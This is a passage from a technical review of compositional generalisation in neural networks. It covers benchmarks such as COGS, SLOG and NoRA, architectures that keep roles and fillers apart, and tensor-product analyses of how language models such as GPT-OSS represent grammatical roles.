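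Scores on the lexical cases soon rose. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) reports that other researchers raised a transformer's overall score from 35 to 81 per cent by changing how it encodes word positions and training it for longer. It also lists nine published results, including 83 per cent for T5, a transformer that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, and 75 per cent for a meta-learning method. Several of the nine exceeded 90 per cent on lexical cases, but all nine scored zero on sentences like "The cake on the table burned". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical successes more modestly, as learning to fill fixed templates.

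The AM-Parser, which is only partly a neural network, has the best result on COGS, with close to perfect accuracy. Its network assigns each word a type that determines what the word can combine with, and hand-written algebraic rules then assemble the meaning.

### Two other designs

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) introduced PCFG SET, an artificial translation task in which the input is a series of operations on strings, such as reversing or repeating them. The paper's contribution was to divide compositionality into five properties and test each separately. The systematicity test combines two operations that the network has seen in training, but never together. Vegner and colleagues classify this as a weak test because each operation has probably appeared in most positions before. The productivity test uses inputs with at least nine operations after training on inputs with at most eight,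 so it requires at least the quasi level. The remaining tests concern synonyms, the order in which a network combines parts, and whether it applies rules to exceptions.

CFQ uses more realistic questions, which the network must turn into database queries. *-CFQ* (2020) gives this example: "Which art director of [Stepping Sisters 1932] was a parent of [Imre Sándorházi]?" The program that generates the questions records which rules it used for each one and in which combinations. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) uses these records to divide the questions so that individual rules are about equally common in training and test, while the combinations differ by a chosen amount, called the compound divergence, instead of being classed only as seen or unseen. It found that accuracy fell steadily as this divergence rose. Accuracy was closely related to compound divergence (R² between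 0.81 and 0.88), whereas differences in length explained little of its variation (0.11 to 0.22).

Kim and Linzen object that a split made this way need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, and that its test combinations may only be rarer in training, whereas those in COGS never occur there. For the same reason, CFQ has no clear place on Hadley's scale. Prompting a large language model to work through smaller pieces has been effective on CFQ, as it was on SCAN. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues used this method in 2022 and averaged 95 per cent on the hardest splits.

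### When the notation is the obstacle

COGS requires models to output a particular string of symbols, although infinitely many strings could express the same meaning. Wu and colleagues investigated how much of models' failure on COGS was due to the choice of string.

The first change was to delete the "x" and the underscore in front of each variable number, which carry no information. This raised a transformer's accuracy from 62.4 to 81.1 per cent on one lexical test, in which names that occurred only on their own in training must serve as objects.

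Deep nesting was a harder problem. A more deeply nested sentence is also longer, and because COGS names variables after word positions, a long sentence needs numbers that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which supplied longer outputs and higher numbers but no deeper nesting. Scores on deep nesting then rose above the best published ones. This fits Kim and Linzen's error analysis, which found that in 90.3 per cent of the errors on nested sentences the output ended too soon, while only 0.5 per cent had the right structure and wrong numbers. Length seems to have mattered more than depth or unfamiliar numbers.

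In the case of "The cake on the table burned", the training data always place phrases like "on the table" late in the sentence, so these phrases always appear with high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", and scattered the filler word "um" through some sentences. This raised the transformer's score from 0 to 20.5 per cent. They also tried adding subjects such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", and one version of this raised the score to 82.7 per cent. But that change gives the network examples of subjects with something attached, so the result is better evidence about what training data must contain than about notation.

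ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, includes the shorter notation, the joined examples, the fronted objects and the "ums". The small networks now scored above zero on every structural case. ReCOGS is still harder than COGS overall because it also replaces each variable number with a random one, and accuracy dropped when the numbers no longer matched word positions. The old notation had therefore understated some abilities and overstated others. Another rewriting of COGS, which has no variables, produced much higher scores, but Wu and colleagues point out that it loses part of the meaning. In that notation, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which could involve two zebras.

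The zero scores from 2020 were therefore not a clean measure of whether networks can combine structures. The corrected scores are still low. On the revised version of the cake sentence, a recurrent network averaged 13.4 per cent and the transformer 4.5 per cent.

### SLOG and the harder structures

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) addresses another distortion, which is that 86 per cent of COGS is lexical, so a system can fail every structural case and still score above 80 per cent. SLOG has 17 structural cases and no lexical ones. It adds relative clauses ("Noah saw the cat that froze" in training, "The cat that froze smiled" in the test), questions, and clauses nested in the middle of other clauses. Its training set includes nesting to depths 0, 1, 2 and 4. Its test set includes depth 3, which falls within the training range, and depths 5 to 12, which go beyond it. Li and colleagues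 also score answers by meaning, so the order of clauses and the names of variables in an answer no longer matter.

The table shows some of the cases. LLaMA is a pretrained language model from Meta. The last column gives the best result so far, from *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, July 2026).

| Test case | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Wei's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
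| Nested phrases ("in the box on the mat"), depth 3 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| The same, depth 5 to 12 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Clauses nested in the middle, depth 5 to 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| "The cake on the table burned" | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 | 99.6 |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 0.4 | 73.5 | 41.4 | 99.7 |
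| **All 17 cases** | **40.6** | **40.1** | **70.8** | **90.7** |

T5 and LLaMA can handle clauses nested to a depth that falls between those in their training examples, but they mostly cannot handle deeper nesting than they were trained on. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that extra pretraining on grammatical transformations raised T5's score on the most deeply nested clauses by 8 or 14 percentage points, depending on the version.

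Wei's system, like the AM-Parser, has a network that assigns types to words and fixed rules that combine them. The main difference is that Wei's types record whether a word combines with something on its left or on its right. Using a more powerful pretrained network to read the sentence then raised the score from 75.9 to 90.7 per cent. This is a strong result for the hybrid approach but less so for networks by themselves, because a person wrote the combination rules and chose the 26 types, including four specifically to cover SLOG's relative clauses and questions.

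An earlier system of Wei's, described in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), learned its combination rules from data instead and scored 67.3 per cent. On questions containing modified nouns, it scored 41.4 per cent. When Wei sorted the 1,000 test sentences by grammatical pattern, the system got every sentence right in six patterns and every sentence wrong in the other four. Wei attributes the failures to a lack of questions and relative clauses in the training set. Li and colleagues list both among their training sentences, so this cannot be the full explanation.

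### Why the rankings disagree

Models with similar average scores can also have very different strengths. T5 and LLaMA have almost the same overall score on SLOG, but T5 is far better on questions about what someone gave and far worse on questions about whom they gave it to. A benchmark with more questions of one kind would rank the two models differently. Vegner and colleagues cite work from 2023 which found that datasets intended to test the same ability rank the same methods differently.

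The benchmarks differ in what they withhold from training, in how their answers are written and scored, and in their share of lexical cases. Each difference can favour one method over another. For example, the recurrent network did better than the transformer on the cake sentence in ReCOGS. A parser whose rules were sufficient for COGS could not represent some of the constructions in SLOG, and scored zero on two cases there. A method's result on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its result on another, even if it has solved the first.

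Researchers also disagree about why new structures are harder than new words. The usual view, reflected in the title of *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022), is that the difficulty lies in the networks. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, blame the datasets, which have many different words but very few kinds of structure. They made new versions of SCAN, COGS and SLOG with more or less variety in words and in structures, and found that greater variety went with better generalisation equally for both. If they are right, the gap between lexical and structural scores comes partly from the design of the tests. Their finding is also in tension with CFQ's assumption that greater compound divergence makes a test harder, since variety in the training data can increase that divergence.

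Researchers also disagree about whether the structural tests are fair. The COGS training set is consistent with a language in which phrases like "on the plate" can attach only to objects. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible learner could conclude this, but still think the test is worth running. Moisio and colleagues agree, and consider the strictest definition of fairness too strict because it excludes all three structural cases. A score of zero on such a test may mean that the network learned a different rule from the one people would choose, rather than no rule.

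### Reasoning about relations

*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to reasoning instead of sentences. Its benchmark, NoRA, consists of short stories that state facts about people. A model has to name every relationship between two given items that follows from the story. The same rules apply in every story, for example that colleagues live in the same place, but the model has to learn them from examples.

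In earlier benchmarks of this type, a chain of facts always led from one person to the other. For example, if B is A's brother and C is B's daughter, then C is A's niece. Some researchers had built that assumption into their networks, but NoRA includes problems that violate it. Suppose that John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and is a schoolmate of Eve. Schoolmates are under age, and children who are under age live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome too. Without the fact about Eve, John could be an adult living away from home, yet that fact is not on any path between Mary and Rome.

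Training problems involve at most six steps of inference and two off-path facts, and each difficult test set exceeds one of these limits. The best networks solved 90.0 per cent of new problems within both limits and 74.1 per cent of problems with more than six steps. With three or more off-path facts, the best score was 6.0 per cent, or 11.0 per cent for networks trained and tested on stories without ambiguous facts.

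Das and colleagues found reasons to doubt some of their own results. Problems with many steps tended to be easy in other ways. After they controlled for this, the accuracy of one of the best networks fell from above 80 per cent on four-step problems to between about 20 and 60 per cent on six-step ones. Many of the ambiguous stories also had shortcuts to the right answer. The off-path failure is more robust, because the networks still failed on a second version built to guarantee that the training data contain what is needed. In that version, every test problem is a combination of training problems. But the ranking of the networks was not stable here either. On a further dataset about genes, drugs and diseases, a network that had done badly on off-path family problems overtook the previous leader.

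They also tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, giving them the full list of rules. On unambiguous problems without off-path facts, o3 was almost perfect. With three off-path facts, its accuracy dropped sharply, and it got none of the seven-step problems right. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these results only describe models from 2025.

### What a pretrained model has already read

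All these designs depend on knowing what was in the training data. For a network that starts from random weights and learns only from COGS, "hedgehog" as an object is new. T5 and LLaMA had already processed huge amounts of ordinary English, where "hedgehog" is often an object. If such a model handles "The baby liked the hedgehog", its score doesn't show whether it applied a general rule about nouns or relied on having seen that word in that role. In Hadley's terms, a test of the strong level has become a test of the weak one.

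Removing a sentence from the benchmark's training set doesn't remove it from the model's pretraining text, which researchers can rarely search. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) notes that the training data of large models are often not public, so researchers cannot easily tell whether supposedly novel words were new to the model. Retraining such a model on a controlled selection of text is usually too expensive. SCAN's commands and answers have also been on the public web for years, so models may have seen them in pretraining.

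Prior exposure to a structure makes a model's success on it hard to interpret, but does not explain its failure. T5 must have read many sentences with subjects like "the cake on the table", yet it scored 0.8 per cent on them in SLOG. Either it did not represent such subjects in a usable way, or it could not connect what it knew of English to an unfamiliar notation. Moisio and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which pretrained models had no trouble with the same sentences, a result the researchers attributed to the models' earlier exposure to the structure.

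Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to networks they have trained themselves, which would exclude nearly every model in wide use.

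## Tests with unseen fillers, and networks built to pass them

Researchers can rule out prior exposure by testing a network on newly invented fillers. When "otter" first appears as a subject, the network has already processed the word in other positions, and training has adjusted its vector. Training has not adjusted the vector of a filler that never occurred in it, so the network can succeed only by handling the role in the same way whatever fills it. This test is stricter than Hadley's strong level, where the word is new to one position but not to the others.

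Infants can pass a version of this test. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) describes a 1999 study in which Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds made-up syllables in a pattern such as ABA ("ga ni ga") or ABB ("ga ni ni"). The infants recognised the pattern in new syllables. Neural networks tended to learn the particular syllables instead.

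The test can also be unfair. Many networks answer by choosing from a fixed list of words, with one output unit per word. Each training step raises the score of the correct word and lowers the others, so if "otter" is never the correct answer, training only lowers its score. Such a network might learn that the answer is whichever animal came second and still be unable to output "otter". Inputs have a similar problem if each word has its own unit, because the connections from an unused unit keep their random starting values. A fair test needs fillers built from shared components, such as the pixels of an image, and a way of answering that does not require training on the specific answer being tested.

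### Who was the poet?

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, used short stories about an evening of poetry at a coffee shop. The stories have six roles: subject, friend, emcee, poet, drink and dessert. A network reads a story one word at a time, then a query such as "qpoet", and must produce the filler of that role. If the story contains "poet_performs chris", the answer is Chris. The plot varies, so the poet's name does not always come at the same point.

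Each word is a random vector of 50 numbers. The network outputs 50 numbers, and a program picks the word whose vector is most similar. No output unit is tied to a particular name, which removes much of the unfairness.

The later journal version, *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge*, compares four recurrent networks: a basic recurrent network, an LSTM, a Fast Weights network and a Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC). The LSTM has gates, which are learned multipliers that control how much old state it keeps and how much new input it lets in. The Fast Weights network has an extra weight matrix that changes as it reads the story. The DNC has a controller that writes to and reads from a separate table of memory slots.

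| Fillers in training | Fillers in the test | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six for each role | The same ones | 2% | All four networks did far better than chance |
| Six for each role | New ones | 2% | All four scored 0% |
| New random vectors in every story | New ones | 0.8% | Fast Weights and the DNC learned all six queries, the LSTM only the one about the subject, and the basic network none reliably |

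The score of 0 per cent is below chance because the networks always named a filler from the training set, which could not be right. The training set of about 63,000 stories had only six possible poets, so the networks had learned to pick one of those six. Using new fillers in every story made that shortcut useless.

Even with varied fillers, the LSTM could answer questions about the subject, whose name always appears in the same position, but not about roles whose position varied. Making it much wider or deeper raised its overall accuracy to only 25–30 per cent. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an even larger LSTM would succeed.

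The two successful networks kept the fillers mostly in their extra memory. When the query arrived, Chen and colleagues could recover all the fillers from the fast weights or the memory slots, but generally not from the rest of the network's state. The DNC tended to write each role's filler to particular slots and read from them when asked about that role, so a filler's location indicated its role. The Fast Weights network updates its matrix with outer products of its own state. This resembles Smolensky's method of binding, except that training determines what gets multiplied.

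Chen and colleagues also ran the equivalent of the otter test. They took 1,000 fillers, barred each from one of four roles during training, and then tested only the barred pairings. Both memory networks scored 100 per cent. The Fast Weights network still retained some information about which fillers were typical. In a related experiment, its answers were closest to the correct vector but leaned slightly towards the kind that usually filled the role. The DNC's answers showed no such lean.

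No network consistently handled stories whose parts came in a different order. The ability to accept any filler therefore did not extend to unfamiliar story structures.

### Withholding up to 97 of 100 fillers

Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, object that after enough random vectors in the story task, a network might handle a new one because it resembles some it has already processed. They therefore used 100 images of written characters and trained networks on as few as three of them.

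Their task is a simplified version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test. The first row shows three shapes, such as a diamond, a triangle and a circle. The second row shows two of them, in any order, and the network has to supply the third. When 97 of the 100 images are withheld, the network trains on the other three, which make only 36 different problems.

Sinha and colleagues compared an LSTM, a simplified Neural Turing Machine (NTM) and their own Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). The NTM has an external memory, and a version of it had succeeded in Chen and colleagues' 2019 experiments. In some runs the networks had to draw the missing image, and in others they chose it from four options. Sinha and colleagues also varied whether they first trained the image coder, which turns images into vectors and back, on all 100 images. The table gives percentage accuracy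 on the withheld images, or on new arrangements of the training images where none were withheld.

| Condition | Network | 0 withheld | 50 | 85 | 95 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the answer; coder practised on all images | LSTM | 100 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | NTM | 100 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | ESBN | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Choose from four; withheld images entirely new | LSTM | 93 | 85 | 70 | 28 | n/a |
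| | NTM | 95 | 91 | 82 | 28 | n/a |
| | ESBN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | n/a |
| Draw the answer; withheld images entirely new | LSTM | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | NTM | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | ESBN | 100 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Chance is 25 per cent when the network chooses among four options. This test cannot be run with 97 images withheld because the options require four images. The LSTM and the NTM got gradually worse as the number of training images fell, which suggests that they had learned part of the rule but still relied on familiar shapes.

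The ESBN's results show that an unfair output can almost entirely hide a network's ability to apply a rule to new fillers. The ESBN chose entirely new images almost perfectly but could hardly ever draw them. Sinha and colleagues presume that its decoder had never learned to construct those images.

### How the ESBN keeps roles and fillers apart

The ESBN has two streams. One turns each image into a vector. The other is a controller that produces a tag at each step and never receives the image vectors. The network stores each tag with the vector of the image from the same step. When a new image arrives, the network uses dot products to compare the image's vector with the stored ones, then sends the controller the tags of the best matches.

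Suppose the sequence is diamond, triangle, diamond. At the third step, the new vector matches the first one, so the controller gets back the tag from step one, which indicates only that the first item has appeared again. It would receive the same information if two other shapes followed the same pattern, even shapes it had never encountered. To draw an answer, the controller produces a tag, and the memory returns the image vector stored beside it.

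This separation was designed by hand, but the network learned the tags during training. Webb, Sinha and Cohen found that the tags for new images overlapped heavily with those for training images, as one would expect if the tags stood for roles.

They tested the network on three other tasks: judging whether two images are the same, matching pairs of images that show the same relation, and completing patterns such as ABA. With all but two to five images withheld from training, the ESBN scored between 95 and 100 per cent on all four tasks. It learned the same/different task from only four training problems. A transformer scored 72.3 per cent on that task and 79.8 per cent on matching pairs, where chance is 50 per cent for both. It scored 32.1 per cent on the missing-shape task, where chance is 25 per cent.

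These scores evidently depend on temporal context normalisation as well as the two streams. Every network in that comparison used this normalisation, which rescales each image vector relative to the other images in the same problem. Without it, the ESBN scored about 50 per cent on the same/different task even when no images were withheld, and its score on the missing-shape task with 95 withheld fell from 99.7 to 62.0 per cent. Webb, Sinha and Cohen did not tune the versions without normalisation further, so these lower scores may understate what the ESBN can do by itself. The networks also received the images one at a time, so they did not have to separate the objects in a scene.

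An NTM could in principle learn to keep roles and fillers apart, and its success on the story task suggests that it sometimes does. Webb, Sinha and Cohen conclude that in practice it does not when it has few training examples. The ESBN has this separation built in, so it needs much less data.

### Passing on only relations

*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) groups the ESBN with other designs in which the later parts of the network receive information about how items relate, but not about the items themselves. For a set of input items x₁, …, xₙ, the later parts receive only the values r(xᵢ, xⱼ) for pairs of items, where *r* is usually a dot product of two vectors computed from the items.

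CoRelNet does this without an external memory. It compares all the items at once and passes on a grid of their similarities. If "dog" and "cat" have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, "dog, cat, dog" gives the grid with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). "Plane, car, plane" gives the same grid if its vectors meet the same condition. A network that has learned to associate this grid with ABA can recognise the pattern in any such items. For new images, the result still depends on the encoder giving different objects sufficiently different vectors.

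The dot product of *a* and *b* is the same as that of *b* and *a*, so the grid cannot represent which of two things is larger. The Abstractor, a variant of the transformer, computes a separate query and key for each item, so the product of *a*'s query and *b*'s key can differ from the product of *b*'s query and *a*'s key. It then uses these products to mix vectors that identify the items, for example by position, but contain nothing about their content. According to Webb and colleagues, the Abstractor was much faster than an ordinary transformer at learning to sort objects.

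The Relation Net also compares every pair of items, but it uses a general-purpose network instead of a dot product. Details of the items can therefore reach the later parts of the network, which makes it more prone to shortcuts. Comparing items is not enough to prevent shortcuts if those later parts can still respond to the items' other features.

These designs don't need labelled roles, but their designers have to decide that only relations matter. That assumption holds for ABA patterns but not for language in general. For example, a reader needs to know what the words mean to find the verb in "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana". Webb and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning mixes abstract structure with content, and suggest letting a controlled amount of other information through. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*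 (2024) reports that the bottleneck can also help a network represent the relevant features of objects separately.

### Roles that direct attention

In *Systematicity Emerges in Transformers when Abstract Grammatical Roles Guide Attention*, Chakravarthy, Russin and O'Reilly (2022) divided the transformer into a role stream, which supplies the queries and keys, and a filler stream, which supplies the values. The words' content therefore reaches the output but cannot affect where attention goes. The Abstractor has the opposite arrangement, in which the items determine where attention goes and the vectors it moves carry no content.

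Chakravarthy and colleagues tested the two-stream transformer on SCAN's "jump" split, which tests new combinations, not an unseen filler. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.19 per cent accuracy. The two-stream version averaged 16.2 per cent, but its results varied widely between runs. Setting small attention weights to zero raised accuracy to 85.6 per cent. Training the role stream to predict the roles of the output actions instead raised it to 87.4 per cent, and making both changes raised it to 92.7 per cent.

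The improvement depended on labels that people had assigned. The role stream received the same label for "jump", "walk", "run" and "look", while every other word had its own label. When the role stream received the original words instead, accuracy fell to 2.8 per cent. Putting the labels into the filler stream and the words into the role stream reduced accuracy to 0.22 per cent. Using shared labels for more words, such as one label for both "left" and "right", also made the results worse.

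The shared label supplies the evidence about "jump" that Lake and Baroni thought their network might lack. The experiment therefore shows where a transformer can use this information, but not how it could learn it. Russin, Jo and colleagues had earlier built a recurrent network that learned its two streams without role labels (*Systematicity in a Recurrent Neural Network by Factorizing Syntax and Semantics*). It averaged 78.4 per cent on the same split, but with a standard deviation of 27.4 points between runs.

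All these designs date from before 2025, and the tests involved small networks. Even then, a network could succeed without a special architecture. Chakravarthy and colleagues list a result of 98.3 per cent on the "jump" split for a pretrained T5 with 11 billion weights, and later research has found symbol-like mechanisms in transformers not designed to have them. Webb and colleagues accepted in 2023 that abstraction can emerge with enough scale and data, but they argued for the relational bottleneck because people learn abstract concepts from far less data.

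### Seven architectures compared in 2026

The choice between standard architectures can also make a difference. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2026), in *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained 140 models with seven architectures to turn sentences into vectors that represent the situations in which the sentences are true. Their 2025 slides on an earlier stage of the project describe a miniature world with three people, three games, three toys and four locations. The training set had about 6,500 sentences.

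The hardest test pairs a familiar person with a familiar toy that the person never played with in training, such as Charlie with the doll, so both the sentence and the situation are new. In an easier test, only the sentence is new, because a training sentence described the same situation using a synonym.

The scoring guards against a network that learns only the general type of event. After "Charlie beats Heidi", such a network might record only that someone won and someone lost. The score compares the probability of each possible fact *a* before and after the sentence *z*. If the sentence makes the fact more likely, the score is (P(a|z) − P(a)) / (1 − P(a)), so a rise from 0.3 to 0.65 scores 0.5. If it makes the fact less likely, the score is the change divided by P(a), which is negative. The final result is the score for what the sentence describes minus the score for competing events,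 such as Heidi winning.

When matched for size, the architectures performed about equally well on the easy tests. On the hardest one, the LSTM and a similar gated network called the GRU did significantly better than the transformers. A simple recurrent network without gates did not, so Brasoveanu and Dotlacil identify gating, rather than reading words in order, as a critical factor. Adding information about the individual people and things to the target vectors helped most architectures, especially the gated ones. Sentences with more modifiers were harder.

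This ranking does not hold for every task. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a transformer did better than an LSTM on the systematicity test. The networks in the 2025 stage of Brasoveanu and Dotlačil's project also had only about 66,000 weights each, so their results are weak evidence about pretrained transformers with billions of weights.

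## Whether trained networks represent roles separately from fillers

The ESBN and the two-stream transformer keep roles and fillers apart by design. Ordinary networks have no such built-in division, so researchers must examine their internal states to find out whether training has produced one.

Claims about how a network's states represent roles and fillers vary in strength. The weakest is that a separate program can decode the information from a state, for example by working out from the network's state after "cats chase dogs" that the cats are doing the chasing. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so that editing it changes the output in the expected way. A still stronger claim is that the network encodes filler-role pairs by a rule that covers new pairs, so that its code for "otter" as a subject follows from how it represents otters elsewhere and subjects in general.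 An atomic code, which has an unrelated vector for each pair, could satisfy the first two claims but would not satisfy the third.

Researchers usually decode a property from a network's states by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it. Even a very accurate probe is evidence only for the weakest claim, that the property can be decoded. The network may not use the information the probe finds, or the probe may have learned to infer the property from simpler information.

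### Replacing a network's states with a formula

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues developed a more demanding method called DISCOVER. They hypothesise that ordinary networks learn to produce tensor products, which Smolensky proposed in 1990 and which multiply each filler by its role and sum the results. To test this, they replace a network's states with tensor products and see whether the network still works.

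Their simplest example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The network's encoder converts the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector. The analysis has four steps.

1. Choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles are some way of describing their positions.
2. Fit the tensor product formula to the encoder's vectors, by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors and the final transformation until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's.
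3. Use the formula to compute vectors for other lists, and give these to the network's own decoder in place of the encoder's vectors.
4. Count how often the decoder gets the whole answer right.

The table shows the ways of describing positions that McCoy and colleagues compared.

| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | Second | 6 |
| From the right | Third from last | 6 |
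| Both directions | Second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 |
| No order | Present | 1 |

With positions counted in both directions, the decoder was correct at least 99.98 per cent of the time for each of ten trained copies of the reversing network. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked poorly. This makes sense because reversal puts the last letter first.

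The formula is quite rigid, so it could have fit poorly. If roles are positions from the left, for example, the code for Q M Z minus the code for Q S plus the code for V S must equal the code for V M Z. Extra roles give the formula more numbers to adjust, but this does not explain its success, since the 729 neighbour roles did worse than the 21 two-way positions.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis on copying and on interleaving, which takes letters alternately from the two ends of the list. They used four architectures, including a transformer and a network with neither recurrence nor attention. Two-way positions gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3 per cent in the other. They also trained networks to put letters into alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant. The scheme that ignores order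 worked reasonably well on this task, though it had failed on all the others. These networks evidently rely on a record of order mainly when the task requires one.

### What a language model stores at a full stop

Large language models are harder to analyse because they have a vector for every token in every layer. In the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, each token's vector can contain information only about that token and earlier ones, so the full stop is the earliest place where a model could store a whole sentence.

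McCoy and colleagues examined this vector in seven open-weight models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they trained decoders to reproduce the preceding text from the full stop's vector. The decoders always reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly. They typically reproduced over 85 per cent of short lists of nouns and over half of the sentences with more varied grammar, where a single wrong word counted as a failure. The researchers then gave the decoders tensor products in place of the models' vectors. With suitable roles, the decoders did about as well or better.

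Positions in the word order worked best as roles for the varied sentences. Grammatical roles, such as "adjective modifying the subject", did substantially worse. McCoy and colleagues suspected this was because the decoders had to produce words in order, so they trained new decoders to produce diagrams of the sentences' grammar. Word positions still worked best. One possible explanation they give is that the full stop's vector mostly stores a sequence of words, and the new decoders learned to analyse its grammar themselves. If so, a researcher who looked only at the decoders' success would wrongly conclude that the vector contained a grammatical analysis.

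The subject of the simple sentences is always the second word, so results on them cannot show whether the vectors encode grammatical roles or just positions. The perfect scores on these sentences are therefore evidence that the vectors record who helped whom, but not that they would record it the same way for an active sentence and its passive.

A decoder trained on vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reproduced 71 per cent of the varied sentences from the model's own vectors and 96 per cent from the tensor products approximating them. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbolic structure without implementing it exactly. On their interpretation, the model's vectors are noisy versions of tensor products, and the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, but the formula also starts from the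 actual words of the sentence, so it can restore details that the model's vector has lost.

### Moving an adjective inside GPT-OSS

The decoders were separate programs, so their success is not evidence that the language models use what is stored at the full stop. McCoy and colleagues therefore studied GPT-OSS while it performed six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. GPT-OSS was correct on 76 per cent of the syllogisms, 94 per cent of the passives and more than 96 per cent of the items in each of the other four tasks.

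They replaced the model's vectors in every layer, for every token in the part of the prompt that varied, and let the model produce an answer. The most successful formula used roles specific to each task, such as "second letter of list x", and assumed that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. With this formula, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on every task.

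They also edited one part at a time to test whether the model treats the parts separately, which replacing everything at once does not show. For example, if the prompt contains "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtract the code for "polite" as an adjective modifying the object and add the code for "polite" as an adjective modifying the subject. They make the corresponding change at every token whose vector should contain "polite". If the model uses these codes, it should respond as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

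McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. The table gives some of the results.

| Edit | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one number in a calculation with another | Filler | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | Filler | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | Roles | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | Role | 95.0% |
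| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Role | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the runner" from the object to the subject | Roles | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | Roles | 95.8% |

The grammatical edits in the table come from the present-tense task. In this task, moving a relative clause to a different noun sometimes requires the model to change a verb as well, for instance from singular to plural. The model made this change even though the edit did not specify the new verb form.

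McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the target word's vector, without editing those of later tokens. This worked almost as well for changing a filler but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly in that word's vector, while information about its role is spread across the rest of the sentence.

These edits might simply have changed where a word came in the sequence. Word positions had also fitted GPT-OSS fairly well, particularly on the grammatical tasks. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

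- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

The change in word order is the same, but the grammatical change is different. If the edits affected only word order, each would work on the other's sentence. For sentences like these, an edit worked at least 94 per cent of the time on its own sentence and at most 7 per cent of the time on the other. The results for relative clauses were less clear, since some mismatched edits rarely worked but others worked 38 to 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical structure in these tasks, though it seems to use word order to some extent too.

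This is strong evidence that a language model uses information about roles. It is weaker evidence about whether the code is exactly or only approximately symbolic. McCoy and colleagues argue that a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit, so a success rate of 90.3 per cent favours limitivism. But they chose the roles themselves, and a network that exactly implemented a slightly different set of roles would also fail some edits.

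### Withholding pairs from the analysis

A close fit can also be misleading, because the formula is flexible enough to fit an atomic code. In Smolensky's "purely local" case, where every filler and role has its own unit, the final transformation can assign any vector to each filler-role pair, so the formula amounts to a lookup table.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with a network they built to have no systematic binding. Its encoder gave every pair of a letter and a position an unrelated random vector, and they trained only the decoder. The network copied lists almost perfectly, and DISCOVER's formula fitted it well. They then refitted the formula on lists without certain pairs, such as C in third place, and tested it on lists containing those pairs. The formula failed completely on this network but succeeded on another whose encoder computed tensor products.

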